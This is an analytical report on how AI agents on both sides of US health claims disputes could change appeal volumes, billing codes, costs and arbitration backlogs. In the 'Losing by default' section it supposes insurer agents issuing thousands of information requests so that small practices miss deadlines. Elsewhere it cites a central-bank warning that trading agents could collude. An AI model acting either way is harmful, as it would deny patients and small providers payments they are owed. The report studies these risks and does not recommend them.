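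A rise in appeals can mean that an insurer's denials have become worse, or only that appeal letters have become easier to write. An insurer that confuses the two will either ignore a real fault or reward mass filing. This mistake is the closest parallel to the 2010 sell program, which treated heavy trading as a sign of willing buyers.

The insurer also has less reason to hurry than anyone else involved, because it keeps its money while a hospital waits. Even after approval, federal law sets no fixed deadline for an employer plan to pay, only a "reasonable time", according to the Labor Department's guide *Filing a Claim for Your Health Benefits*. But delay costs an employer plan money when it wants to end an approved course of treatment early, because it must give notice soon enough for the patient to appeal and get a decision before the care stops.

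### Losing by default

A side that cannot keep up with the paperwork can lose before anyone judges its case. When an employer plan lacks information on a non-urgent claim, it can extend its deadline and ask for what is missing. The claimant then has at least 45 days to reply, and the plan's deadline is paused in the meantime. An AI agent could write thousands of such requests at almost no cost, each of them reasonable. A hospital with its own agent might answer them the same day, while a practice with two doctors and one billing clerk might miss some and lose the payments.

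The penalties for lateness are also unequal. A patient who misses the 180-day limit generally loses her right to appeal, while an insurer that misses its deadline generally doesn't lose the case. The patient may gain the right to go to court or to an independent reviewer sooner, but that does little to help someone who needs the operation this month.

### One faulty rule, many wrong decisions

A claims system could also repeat one mistake thousands of times, as Knight Capital's router did. Federal rules require employer plans to have safeguards ensuring that similar claimants get the same treatment where appropriate. This protects patients from arbitrary decisions, but it also means that if a plan builds a misreading of its policy into software, the software will apply it to everyone.

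Such an error might last far longer than Knight's 45 minutes. A rule that wrongly denied 2% of a million claims a month would produce 20,000 wrongful denials a month. If patients appealed 0.3% of them, the rate for HealthCare.gov plans in 2024, the insurer would receive 60 appeals. Several reviewers might share these, and each might reverse a few denials without noticing a pattern. If few of the appeals succeeded, the prediction tools that Mello and colleagues describe could prolong the error, which would turn a fault at one company into an emergent failure.

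Claimant-side agents could also help expose the error. When an employer plan relies on an internal rule to deny a claim, it must either disclose the rule or offer a free copy. A single patient learns little from this, but a firm that handles thousands of appeals could notice that a sudden run of denials were based on the same guideline.

The damage would be wider if several insurers bought the faulty software from one supplier. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech on AI and financial stability, the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden cited the disruption caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. She urged authorities to treat simultaneous problems at many firms as more likely than before.

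### How far the comparison with trading holds

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain argued for learning from trading in a podcast interview, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). He said that people write automated rules, or train models, for a world that doesn't yet contain everyone else's rules and models. His best example comes from used-book listings on Amazon and involves neither high speed nor a financial market. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed a book listed for about $2.4 million and began to track its price. One seller seemed to charge 1% less than the other. The second seller, who probably didn't own a copy and planned to buy one if an order came in, charged about 30% more than the first. With those round numbers, each full cycle multiplied the price by 0.99 × 1.30, or about 1.29. At one cycle a day, a $20 book would pass $2 million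 in 46 days.

The book-pricing loop is a better model for claims than the Flash Crash because it was slow and both rules made commercial sense. A hospital could choose higher codes because it expects the insurer to downcode, while the insurer downcodes more because the hospital's codes have risen. Code definitions, contracts and audits would limit that spiral, whereas the book's price could keep rising until somebody noticed.

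Zittrain also argued that when agents from different organizations interact, nobody may be responsible for the combined risk. This applies well to claims, because a hospital tracks the revenue it recovers and an insurer tracks what it pays, but neither has much reason to track what their dispute costs everyone.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the Flash Crash as a feedback loop distinguished by its speed. Competition pushes firms to use programs that act too fast for their supervisors to step in. By that reasoning, claims disputes should be safer than markets as long as people have days to react. But Hammond and colleagues also cite mathematical models in which a mostly slow system with a few fast parts can change abruptly, though they doubt how well such models fit real events. Instant filing combined with slow human review is such a system.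 The paper also warns that agents may all act at once, as the hedge funds did in August 2007, if they follow similar signals or run on the same few AI models.

The evidence behind these arguments is thin. Hammond and colleagues note that most research on unstable interactions uses small, abstract games and simple AI systems. Zittrain called the investigations of the crash "somewhat equivocal".

Trading firms also have little experience so far with the kind of agent now entering claims work. Breeden said in June 2026 that they mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she thought this could change quickly. In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank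 of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. A year later he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, but his warning adds no new cases to the record. The trading failures don't show whether an agent built on a language model would be more likely to notice that $2 million is an absurd price for a used book or to follow its instructions anyway.

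A more damaging objection, that nobody needs the stock market to predict these problems, is largely right about overload and faulty rules. Courts and benefit offices had backlogs, missed deadlines and mass errors long before AI. Trading adds two more specific lessons. Testing each side's software separately can miss a failure that appears only when the two interact, and a familiar measure, such as the number of appeals, can become misleading once the other side's software can raise it with little effort.

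### Predictions that could prove wrong

These predictions cover the next three years. The prior authorization figures that many plans must now publish every year can help test some of them, but others would need data on late decisions and unanswered requests.

- No interaction between agents will cause lasting harm across several insurers within minutes. An incident in which several insurers' denials jumped within an hour because their systems and claimants' agents reacted to each other, and which appeals could not put right, would count against this.
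- Where appeals multiply, insurers will either take longer to answer or approve more appeals automatically. The prediction fails if appeals triple at a large insurer while its response times, staffing and use of automatic approval stay the same.
- The share of appeals that succeed will fall as appealing becomes cheaper, because people will contest weaker cases. If Medicare Advantage plans still reverse about 80% of the denials they reconsider after appeals have tripled, and are not simply approving appeals to clear a backlog, then many of the denials that patients used to accept were probably wrong too.
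- Small practices and patients without help will lose more cases through missed deadlines than large hospitals will. Similar rates of unanswered information requests at large and small providers would be evidence against this.
- The largest batch of wrong denials will come from a faulty rule or update at one insurer or supplier. An investigation that found every system working as designed, with the harm arising only from their interaction, would show that this prediction underrates emergent failures.

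## Does automating both sides make disputes cheaper or more expensive?

Automation almost certainly makes each letter, form and reply cheaper to produce. Total spending on disputes can still rise, because people file more when filing costs less and because each side puts in more effort when the other does. Simple economic models show when this happens, but the evidence for testing them is recent and comes largely from insurers, hospitals and software vendors, all of which have a financial interest in the results.

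### When an appeal is worth filing

If only money matters, a claimant should appeal when the chance of winning multiplied by the amount in dispute exceeds the cost of filing. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (Rediger, 2026) cites an average cost of $25 for a medical practice to rework a denied claim. With a 40% chance of winning, an appeal at that cost makes sense only for claims above $62.50. Software that cuts the cost to $2 lowers the threshold to $5.

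Suppose a clinic has 1,000 denied claims, each with that 40% chance. A hundred are for $500, 300 are for $100 and 600 are for $40. When an appeal costs $25, the clinic appeals the 400 larger claims and spends $10,000. When an appeal costs $2, it appeals all 1,000 and spends $2,000. The insurer still spends $20 in staff time on each reply, so its costs rise from $8,000 to $20,000. Together the two sides now spend $22,000 instead of $18,000, even though the clinic spends $8,000 less.

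If the insurer then cuts its own cost to $2 a reply, the total drops to $4,000, far below the starting point. Automating both sides saves money here because the number of appeals rose only 2.5-fold while the cost of each fell by about 90%. Appeals would have to rise more than elevenfold to cancel the saving. They have room to rise that much in HealthCare.gov plans, where patients appealed just 0.3% of denied claims in 2024. An elevenfold rise there would still leave about 97% of denials uncontested.

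Cheap filing also brings in weaker cases. A $500 claim with a 4% chance of success is worth $20 on average, so it is worth appealing if the appeal costs $2 but not if it costs $25. The calculation is harder for patients, because someone waiting for back surgery, for example, is fighting for her health as well as the money.

Cheaper appeals could also reduce the number of disputes by discouraging bad denials. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies a $100 claim and an appeal would succeed 90% of the time. Issuing the denial costs $5 and answering an appeal costs $20. Compared with paying the claim, the insurer saves almost $95 on average if 0.3% of claimants appeal, but loses $15 if they all do. Denying the claim stops saving money once about 86% of claimants appeal. Patients acting alone would not reach that rate, but agents that appeal every denial might.

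### Why both sides can argue more and gain nothing

The filing rule treats the chance of winning as fixed, but either side can try to improve its chances with a longer letter, another medical study or a more detailed rebuttal. The economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of such contests in 1980. Two sides compete for a prize worth V, here the disputed payment. The claimant puts in x units of effort, the insurer puts in y, and the claimant wins with probability x/(x+y). Each unit of effort costs c.

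The claimant chooses x to maximize V·x/(x+y) − c·x. One more unit of effort raises the expected payment by V·y/(x+y)², so the claimant stops adding effort when that gain falls to c. Likewise, the insurer stops when V·x/(x+y)² equals c. Both conditions hold only if x = y, so each side puts in V/(4c) units of effort. At a cost of c per unit, each side spends V/4.

That last result does not depend on the cost of effort. In a $1,000 dispute where effort costs $50 a unit, each side puts in five units and spends $250. If AI cuts the cost to $5 a unit, each side puts in 50 units and still spends $250. The claimant's chance of winning is one half in both cases, but whoever decides the dispute has ten times as much to read.

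But the two sides seldom automate at the same time. If effort costs the claimant c1 per unit and the insurer c2, the claimant wins with probability c2/(c1+c2), and each side spends V·c1·c2/(c1+c2)². The table shows how the same $1,000 dispute changes as the claimant automates and the insurer later catches up, assuming automation cuts the cost of a unit of effort from $50 to $5.

| Who has automated | Units of effort (claimant, insurer) | Spending by each side | Claimant's chance of winning | Average result after costs (claimant, insurer) |
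|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 5 and 5 | $250 | 50% | $250 and $250 |
| Claimant only | 16.5 and 1.7 | $83 | 91% | $826 and $8 |
| Both sides | 50 and 50 | $250 | 50% | $250 and $250 |

When only the claimant has the software, both sides spend less on the dispute because the insurer largely gives up. A study done at this stage would find a saving of two-thirds. But the insurer can raise its average result from $8 to $250 by automating too, which eliminates the saving. Both sides are then back where they started, minus the price of the software, and neither can stop using it without its average result falling to $8.

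Even if automation leaves spending on each dispute unchanged, it can raise total spending by making smaller claims worth contesting. In the contest between equals, each side comes out V/4 ahead on average, before any fixed cost of opening a case. If opening a case costs the claimant $25, only claims above $100 are worth contesting. If automation cuts that cost to $2, the threshold falls to $8. The two sides together then spend half the value of each newly contested claim on arguing it.

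### What the contest model leaves out

The model's most serious weakness is that effort alone determines who wins in it, whereas a real claim usually has a right answer. The back surgery patient's plan, for example, requires her to try physiotherapy first. If she did, a single page from her record may settle the matter.

The model can allow for this if each unit of the claimant's effort counts m times as much as a unit of the insurer's, where m is higher for a stronger case. With equal costs, the claimant wins with probability m/(m+1) and each side spends V·m/(m+1)². When m is 1, this is the original contest. When m is 9, the claimant wins 90% of the time and each side spends only $90 on the $1,000 dispute, because more argument would barely change the result.

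Much therefore depends on whether AI makes strong and weak cases easier to tell apart. Software that finds a missing test result makes a valid claim look as strong as it is. But if the software writes an equally polished letter for every claim, reviewers can no longer use the quality of the letter as a sign of a strong case, and the outcome depends more on how much effort each side puts in.

Rediger is hopeful that automation can make disputes cheaper, because tools that check a claim against the insurer's rules before anyone submits it can prevent errors that the two sides would otherwise argue about for weeks. By the estimates Rediger cites, administration takes 15% to 30% of US health spending and as much as half of that may be excess, so the possible saving is large. But these estimates don't measure how much of the excess AI would remove, and Rediger warns that the result depends on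 whether payment rules reward anyone for removing it.

Other features of claims disputes limit spending but are not in the model. The two-appeal limit for employer plans keeps the number of rounds low. A reviewer with a complete file may ignore the fifth supporting study. An insurer can also answer thousands of similar appeals with one rule, so its costs need not rise with every filing. But if losing one case would expose a faulty policy that affects thousands of claims, the insurer has more than V at stake and reason to spend more than it would in the model.

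### How billing and downcoding can drive each other

Disputes over billing codes can escalate even when no one files an appeal. US doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels, and the higher levels pay more. A fuller note from an AI scribe supports a higher level, the insurer lowers the level in response, and the provider then documents even more. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, call this a coding arms race. Their example of the insurers' response is a Cigna policy that took effect in October 2025 and automatically reduces many level 4 and level 5 claims by one level unless the records clearly support the higher one.

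Whether such a loop settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose insurers downcode another b points for every extra percentage point of visits that providers bill at a high level, and providers raise their high-level billing by a points for every extra point of downcoding. After an initial rise of 10 points in high-level billing, each further rise is a × b times the one before, so the rises shrink only if a × b is below 1. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, a × b is 0.4, and the rises are 10, 4, 1.6 and so on, adding up to about 17 points. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.8, a × b is 1.2, and the rises keep growing, from 10 to 12 to 14.4 and beyond.

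The used book that Zittrain described is a real example of multipliers whose product is above 1. Michael Eisen, who tracked the listings in 2011, worked out that the exact multipliers were 0.9983 and 1.270589, so every full cycle raised the price by about 27%. The higher listing was about $2.2 million when he first saw it, slightly less than Zittrain recalled. At one cycle a day, it took ten days to reach its peak of about $23.7 million. Then one seller's price fell to $106.23, and the other seller's program changed its price to $134.97. Neither rule used the book's cost or what a reader might pay for it, so nothing within the loop could bring the price down.

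Medical codes face more limits. The scale stops at level 5, and a provider who bills for complexity the record doesn't support risks prosecution for fraud. Providers may also respond to downcoding by appealing, or by adding detail to justify the codes they already use, which would make *a* small. No one appears to have measured either response. Given those limits, the product seems unlikely to stay above 1 for long, but a product of 0.4 would still turn a 10-point rise into one of about 17 points.

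The two sides' interests sometimes align. In Medicare Advantage, Medicare pays an insurer more for members with more recorded illnesses, so a fuller note can benefit both the insurer and the doctor. Dai and colleagues point out that taxpayers then bear the cost until Medicare adjusts its payment formula.

Some insurers look for doctors who bill more high-level visits than their peers. That check works while few doctors use AI, but once most of them do, the average rises and the outliers no longer stand out. Claims have no shared price, but under peer comparison the average level of coding starts to act a little like one, because each provider's billing changes the standard for the rest. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a paper on AI agents in financial markets, makes a similar comparison in an appendix, treating the overall level of billing as a common quantity that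 providers' agents push up together while insurers' agents deny claims together. It argues that tests of either side alone would miss the resulting instability. The appendix reasons by analogy, so this is a hypothesis rather than evidence about real claims.

Stricter checks on codes could also lead providers to avoid complicated patients. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, simulated hospitals that could respond to payment rules by changing their codes, choosing easier patients, delaying care, reducing effort or altering who gets treated first. When they blocked upcoding (billing for more complexity than the care justified), the selection of easier patients more than doubled. The size of the increase depends on the simulation's design, but the direction is plausible because a doctor who expects an insurer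 to downcode every complicated visit has less reason to accept complicated patients.

### What insurers and providers report about prior authorization

The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (April 2026) is the most direct attempt to assess the combined effect. It summarizes a January 2026 workshop with health systems, insurers, technology developers, investors and federal agencies. The organizers promised not to identify speakers, which encourages frankness but prevents others from checking what the speakers said.

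The report puts the cost of each round of a prior authorization request at $40 to $50 for the insurer and $20 to $30 for the provider, or $60 to $80 in total. These estimates come from a 2024 paper and are a baseline for judging AI, not a measurement of its effect. Extra rounds could easily cancel a saving. If AI halved the cost of a round but the typical request took two rounds instead of one, the total cost would not change.

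Several participants had seen "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about each request. One provider complained that the review queue kept growing because bots never stop asking questions. The contest model predicts this once both sides have cheap tools, but it would also happen if badly designed software kept sending incomplete requests, a problem vendors could fix. The report gives no count of messages or rounds. According to the report, only 40% of prior authorization transactions are automated, so most requests still go through people, telephones and fax machines.

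Some of the back-and-forth comes from differences in insurers' rules rather than strategy. Four major insurers together require prior authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes. A clinic that deals with several insurers can easily send the wrong documents. Software that looks up the right rule could prevent that, and early pilots of approval during the patient's visit reportedly had fewer denials.

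The report's headline conclusion, that AI has not reduced costs across the system, is stronger than its evidence supports. According to the body of the report, there is no evidence yet that the average cost per claim has fallen once the price of the AI is included, and it is too soon to tell whether savings will exceed the investment. On this evidence, total costs could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

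Caroline Pearson, who directs the institute, told Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) that nobody currently has an incentive to use AI to remove friction from the system. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, replied that health plans use AI responsibly to improve care and reduce costs. Even real savings might not reach patients. Suhas Gondi, a doctor who has written about AI and waste, argued in the same newsletter that efficiencies mostly turn into profit unless competition forces companies to lower prices, and a few large companies dominate many health care markets.

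### Do AI scribes raise bills?

The evidence on billing is better, although the most striking numbers come from interested parties. According to the Peterson report, after a health system with several hospitals adopted an AI scribe, level 5 visits among established patients rose by 5% and level 4 visits by 7%. Revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per provider per month. These figures come from a document about the scribe company Suki's own product. Dai and colleagues list similar results, including an 11% rise in billed physician work at Riverside Health in Virginia, a figure published by the vendor Abridge.

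An independent study found a much smaller effect. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, between January 2023 and April 2025. They compared the change in billing among the 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with the change among the rest. They measured billing in relative value units, the points that Medicare converts into payment for each service. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the weekly increase is worth $3,044 a year per physician, about a quarter of the Suki figure.

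Higher codes may explain only part of that increase. Physicians who used a scribe also saw 0.8 more patients a week, and if each extra visit was worth about 2.3 units, those visits would account for all of it. The small rise per visit suggests that something changed within the visits too, but the study's data don't show whether the cause was better care, more accurate coding or upcoding. Physicians also chose whether to use a scribe, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't in other ways.

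The share of claims with a denial did not change, which is evidence against an immediate reaction by insurers. But the data end six months before Cigna's downcoding policy began, and a study of denials could miss claims that insurers pay at a lower level.

The financial case for buying a scribe may depend more on higher billing than vendors once admitted. The Peterson report estimates that scribes save each physician about two hours a year. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites a study that found they save two minutes per appointment, which would add up to far more. If the lower estimate is closer, the main financial return is extra revenue, though doctors may still value a tool that makes their work less exhausting.

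*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the analytics company Trilliant Health, covered six large health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established patients. Trilliant thought fuller documentation was a more likely explanation than fraud. The figures are weak evidence for or against an effect of AI, because Trilliant did not compare these systems with others that had no scribes, the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021, and most scribes arrived near the end of the period. Coding levels were also rising more generally. In an earlier Trilliant analysis, the share of physician office visits billed under the main level 4 code rose from 38.5% to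 45.0% between 2018 and 2023.

### The insurers' case against hospitals

Insurers have gone further and blamed AI for specific sums. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analyzed hospital claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans. Hospitals earn more for a stay when they record complications. The share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% in spring 2022 to 59.8% in early 2025 at the 10% of hospitals where it grew fastest, and by 4.2 percentage points at the others. Because the analysts picked the first group for its growth, the gap is less informative than it looks.

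Their findings on childbirth are more persuasive. At hospitals where diagnoses of anemia from blood loss grew most, the share of maternity stays with that diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3%. The share with a blood transfusion, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Part of the rise in diagnoses could come from recording cases that were previously missed, since these hospitals began at about half the rate of the others, and milder anemia doesn't require a transfusion. But when an insurer audited a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays, fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. The insurer chose that system because its coding had grown so fast, so the result should not be applied to hospitals in general.

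Wennberg and colleagues estimate that more intensive coding without more care caused about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024. That is just under two percentage points, enough to matter for premiums. However, they grouped hospitals by coding, not by AI use, and they infer AI's role from the timing.

In September, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimated that hospitals' use of AI coding tools had cost its plans about $942 million more over two years, LaPointe reported. Vendors replied that their tools correct years of incomplete records. Razia Hashmi, an association executive, said there might be "an element of correct coding" but thought it more likely that hospitals were using technology to upcode (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

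Hospitals answer that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an aging population, the movement of simpler care out of hospitals and a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are. The first two trends are real and could explain a gradual rise in coding. The index is weaker evidence because it is calculated from the billing categories that insurers dispute, so more intensive coding raises it even if patients are no sicker. None of these trends easily explains why one diagnosis tripled at some hospitals in three years. The association also notes that insurers describe their members as sicker when that raises their payments from the government.

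Advisory Board (2026) quoted Pearson as saying that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes were increasing coding intensity. She told Axios in April that good data did not yet exist for 2025, when use of the tools spread widely. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health has announced a nationwide study of scribes and spending that could provide some of that data. For now, there is good evidence that billing increases modestly after doctors adopt scribes, but the claim that AI has added billions of dollars of unjustified costs is not well supported.

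### Who pays when insurers respond

Insurers have begun to cut payments anyway. The Peterson report says they use algorithms to lower unusually high visit codes automatically, compare doctors with similar doctors, and pay less for certain additions to a bill. Several insurers paused or withdrew such policies after providers objected and state regulators looked into them. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often lower codes without reading the medical record and then reverse themselves on appeal. The association gives no reversal rate, but if it is right, the cuts create disputes as well as savings.

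A cut that applies to everyone also lowers the income of providers who never raised their codes. Suppose two practices each have 1,000 visits a year, and an insurer pays $130 for a high-level visit and $90 for any other. Both practices bill 40% of visits at the high level, so each earns $106,000. One buys a scribe and starts billing 50% at the high level, which raises its income to $110,000. The insurer then cuts all its rates by just under 2% to bring its total spending back to $212,000. The practice with the scribe still earns about $1,960 more than before, while the other, which changed nothing, earns about $1,960 less.

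The practices that lose out would often be those least able to afford it. Federal data cited in the Peterson report suggest that providers without these tools are more often small, rural and independent. GAO warns that the cost of the software and the need for technical support may keep such practices from adopting it. Dai and colleagues expect late adopters to miss the temporary gain and then work under the lower rates that follow. Nobody has yet measured how the cuts affect practices with and without AI.

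If the second practice in the example buys a scribe, it too will bill $110,000 at the old rates. To hold its spending at $212,000, the insurer must cut rates again. Both practices then return to $106,000, and each now has to pay for the software out of that amount.

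## What happened when US medical payment arbitration was flooded with disputes?

In April 2022 the US government opened an arbitration process for certain medical bills, expecting about 17,000 disputes a year. In 2025 it received 2,559,375, about 150 times as many. Federal agencies publish data on each decision, which provides an unusually detailed record of what happens when one side of a payment dispute can file in bulk and usually wins.

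### How the arbitration works

A patient at a hospital in her insurer's network can still be treated by a doctor outside the network. Before 2022, that doctor could send her a large bill. The No Surprises Act, which Congress passed in 2020, limits what the patient owes and leaves the doctor and the insurer to settle the rest. It covers out-of-network emergency care, other out-of-network care at in-network hospitals, and air ambulances.

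Suppose an out-of-network emergency doctor bills $900 and the insurer pays $200, its benchmark rate for the service. The law calls this rate the qualifying payment amount and generally defines it as the insurer's median in-network price in 2019, adjusted for inflation. If the doctor wants more, she must first open a negotiation with the insurer, which lasts 30 business days. If they don't agree, she has four business days to file a dispute on a federal website. An arbitrator, one of a small number of government-certified companies, checks whether the dispute is eligible and asks each side for a final offer. The arbitrator must then pick one of the two offers.

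Each side pays the government a fee, which was $115 until June 2026 and is now $15. The loser also pays the arbitrator's fee. For most of 2024, that fee was between $200 and $840 for a single dispute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* (2025).

In theory, this "baseball-style" design encourages moderate offers, because an extreme offer is likely to lose. It works less well when one side won't moderate its offer. Suppose the arbitrator thinks $600 is fair and picks whichever offer is closer. If the insurer offers its $200 benchmark, the doctor wins with any offer between $600 and $1,000. In 2024, about 47% of insurers' offers were at or below the benchmark.

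Many small bills are also worth contesting despite the fees. If the doctor has an 85% chance of winning, pays the old $115 fee and would owe the arbitrator $400 if she lost, filing makes money on average whenever a win would bring in more than about $206. Filers can combine similar bills in one dispute. If 20 bills share the $115 fee and a $600 arbitrator's charge, and the arbitrator decides them all the same way, the threshold drops to about $12 a bill. The cost of preparing the case would raise both figures.

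### Who files and how often they win

| Period | Disputes filed | Disputes closed | Backlog at end (calculated) | Decisions won by providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, from April 15 | 200,112 | 54,821 | 145,000 | No figure |
| 2023 | 679,156 | 311,863 | 513,000 | 80% |
| 2024 | 1.46 million | 1.37 million | 600,000 | 85% |
| January–June 2025 | 1,186,812 | 1,349,343 | 440,000 | 88% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,372,563 | 1,449,900 | 360,000 | 85% |

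The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the Congressional Research Service, and the 2025 figures come from CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*. The forecast of 17,000 a year appears in *The No Surprises Act IDR Process*, an analysis of the 2025 data by Hoadley, Watts and colleagues. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) puts the official forecast for the first year at roughly 22,000. Filings in 2022 were at least nine times either figure, although the process was open for less than nine months that year.

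Either side may file, but providers and their representatives filed 99.9% of disputes in the first half of 2025. Mansell and Gallamore (2026), in *New data, same problem*, calculated that four companies filed nearly half of the year's disputes: HaloMD (19%), Team Health (12%), SCP Health (10%) and Radiology Partners (7%). The last three are medical groups backed by private equity. HaloMD, a Texas company that runs disputes for thousands of providers, has grown quickly since 2023, when it accounted for 1% of the billed items in dispute.

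HaloMD advertises its service as "risk-free" because it earns nothing until a dispute ends in a settlement or an award. A clinic that hires it therefore has little reason to leave any eligible bill uncontested. Researchers cited by the Congressional Research Service point out that such companies may also help small practices that could not manage the process alone.

As the number of disputes grew, providers' success rate rose from 80% in 2023 to 88% in early 2025, then slipped to 85%. This is evidence against the earlier prediction that a smaller share of appeals will succeed as appealing becomes cheaper, because providers should have won less often if cheaper filing mainly brought in weaker cases. The prediction may fail where many winnable cases have gone unfiled, or where the decision rules favor the side that files.

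Federal officials have interpreted the volume of disputes in very different ways. *Clearing the Independent Dispute Resolution Backlog* (2025), by the Departments of Health and Human Services, Labor, and the Treasury, says the volume "demonstrates the magnitude of the surprise billing crisis". In July 2026 a CMS spokesperson told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the system is being gamed to get higher prices", according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. The number of filings can't show which view is right, because underpaid doctors and opportunistic ones would both file many disputes.

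### How much of the filing is automated

Nobody appears to have published a count of the disputes that software writes or files. HaloMD advertises its "AI-driven infrastructure" in *No Surprises Act Leading Experts*, but advertising is poor evidence of how much work the AI does. The company's 19% share amounts to about 486,000 disputes in 2025, or nearly 2,000 every working day. Staff could hardly prepare that many without some software, but templates and an ordinary database might be enough, since many disputes concern the same few services and insurers.

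The timing also suggests that AI was not needed to start the flood. Filings in 2022 far exceeded the forecast, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November of that year. Davis Wright Tremaine lists four reasons that federal departments give for the volume, none of which is automation: complaints that insurers set the benchmark too low, little real negotiation beforehand, website shutdowns after court rulings, and many allegedly ineligible disputes.

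Insurers can buy AI for these disputes too. Fierce Healthcare's *Zelis rolls out AI solution to help payers navigate No Surprises Act* describes a product that challenges ineligible filings and looks for patterns in arbitrators' and providers' behavior. No published data measure either side's use of such tools, so the federal process is evidence of the effects of cheap bulk filing rather than of AI agents. Agents matter here because they could make bulk filing just as cheap in disputes that no company like HaloMD has yet found worth pursuing.

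### What providers won

In the second half of 2025, the winning offer was above the benchmark in about 87% of decisions. Mansell and Gallamore, who write for the Niskanen Center think tank and want to replace arbitration with a fixed payment rate, found that the median winning offer had reached four times the benchmark. For emergency care, the multiple was between 2.5 and 3 throughout 2024. For surgery, it rose from about 3 in early 2023 to roughly 15 at the end of 2025, and for neurology from just over 3 to nearly 30 by mid-2025.

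Some of the highest multiples apply to small benchmark amounts. Among 2024 neurology awards of more than 30 times the benchmark, the median benchmark was $76, and 30 times that is about $2,300. That is still a large payment for a $76 service, but much less alarming than 30 times the price of an operation.

Part of the rise could come from a feedback loop. CMS reports that providers often base their offers on what the same insurer has previously paid out of network. If those payments include earlier awards, each win supports a higher offer next time, much as each used-book listing raised the other. The pattern fits surgery and neurology, but a loop operating in every specialty would also have raised emergency awards, which stayed flat, and radiology awards, which fell from over six times the benchmark in early 2024 to about five times by the end of that year.

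Total payouts reached almost $15 billion in 2025, more than triple the 2024 figure and more than six times what in-network providers would have received, according to the *Journal*'s analysis. The comparison with in-network prices exaggerates arbitration's effect, because out-of-network doctors were already expensive before the law. Mansell and Gallamore cite a Brookings analysis that compared awards in 2024 decisions with earlier out-of-network payments. In that analysis, the average emergency award was close to the earlier level, while the average imaging award was 2 to 2.4 times as high.

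Estimates of the overall cost differ even more. Georgetown researchers put the extra costs at $22 billion (Parduhn, 2026, *No Surprises dispute resolution has generated $22B in extra costs, research finds*), but groups of specialty providers dispute that number. A HaloMD study concluded that the law had saved at least $1 billion on out-of-network emergency care, but independent experts criticized its method (Parduhn, 2026, *HaloMD says No Surprises is lowering spending on emergency care*).

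Providers also argue that the benchmark is artificially low, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court partly agreed. When calculating the benchmark, insurers may no longer include "ghost rates", which are contract prices for services a provider doesn't perform, or leave out bonus payments, according to Parduhn (2026), in *5th Circuit strikes down No Surprises billing benchmark in win for providers*. A higher benchmark would make awards look less extreme, but some patients would pay more because their share of the bill generally depends on the benchmark, not the award.

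The disputes themselves are expensive. In the first half of 2025, the two sides paid $844 million in fees, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The fees came to about $625 for each dispute that arbitrators closed.

### How the backlog grew and then shrank

At the start of 2025, more than 600,000 disputes were waiting. By the end of June, another 1,186,812 had been filed and 1,349,343 had been closed, which leaves a backlog of about 437,000. That is close to the 430,000 that Hoadley and colleagues give for late June.

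At the pace of early 2025, arbitrators needed about 2.7 months to work through the disputes open in January. By December the backlog had shrunk to about 1.5 months of work.

Waits can become long even before filings exceed capacity, because disputes arrive unevenly and arbitrators can't recover the time they spend idle. In the simplest standard model, which has one arbitrator and random arrivals and decision times, the average dispute takes T/(1 − u) from filing to decision, where T is the average time needed to decide one case and u is filings as a share of capacity. If T is one day, the average dispute takes two days when u is 50%, ten days when it is 90% and 100 days when it is 99%. Going from 90% to 99% takes only 10% more filings but makes the process ten times slower. Waits would be shorter if several arbitrators shared one queue, but they would still rise steeply near full capacity.

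For most of its first three years, the federal process received more disputes than arbitrators could close. The number they closed equaled 27% of the number received in 2022 and 46% in 2023, partly because court rulings repeatedly suspended the process.

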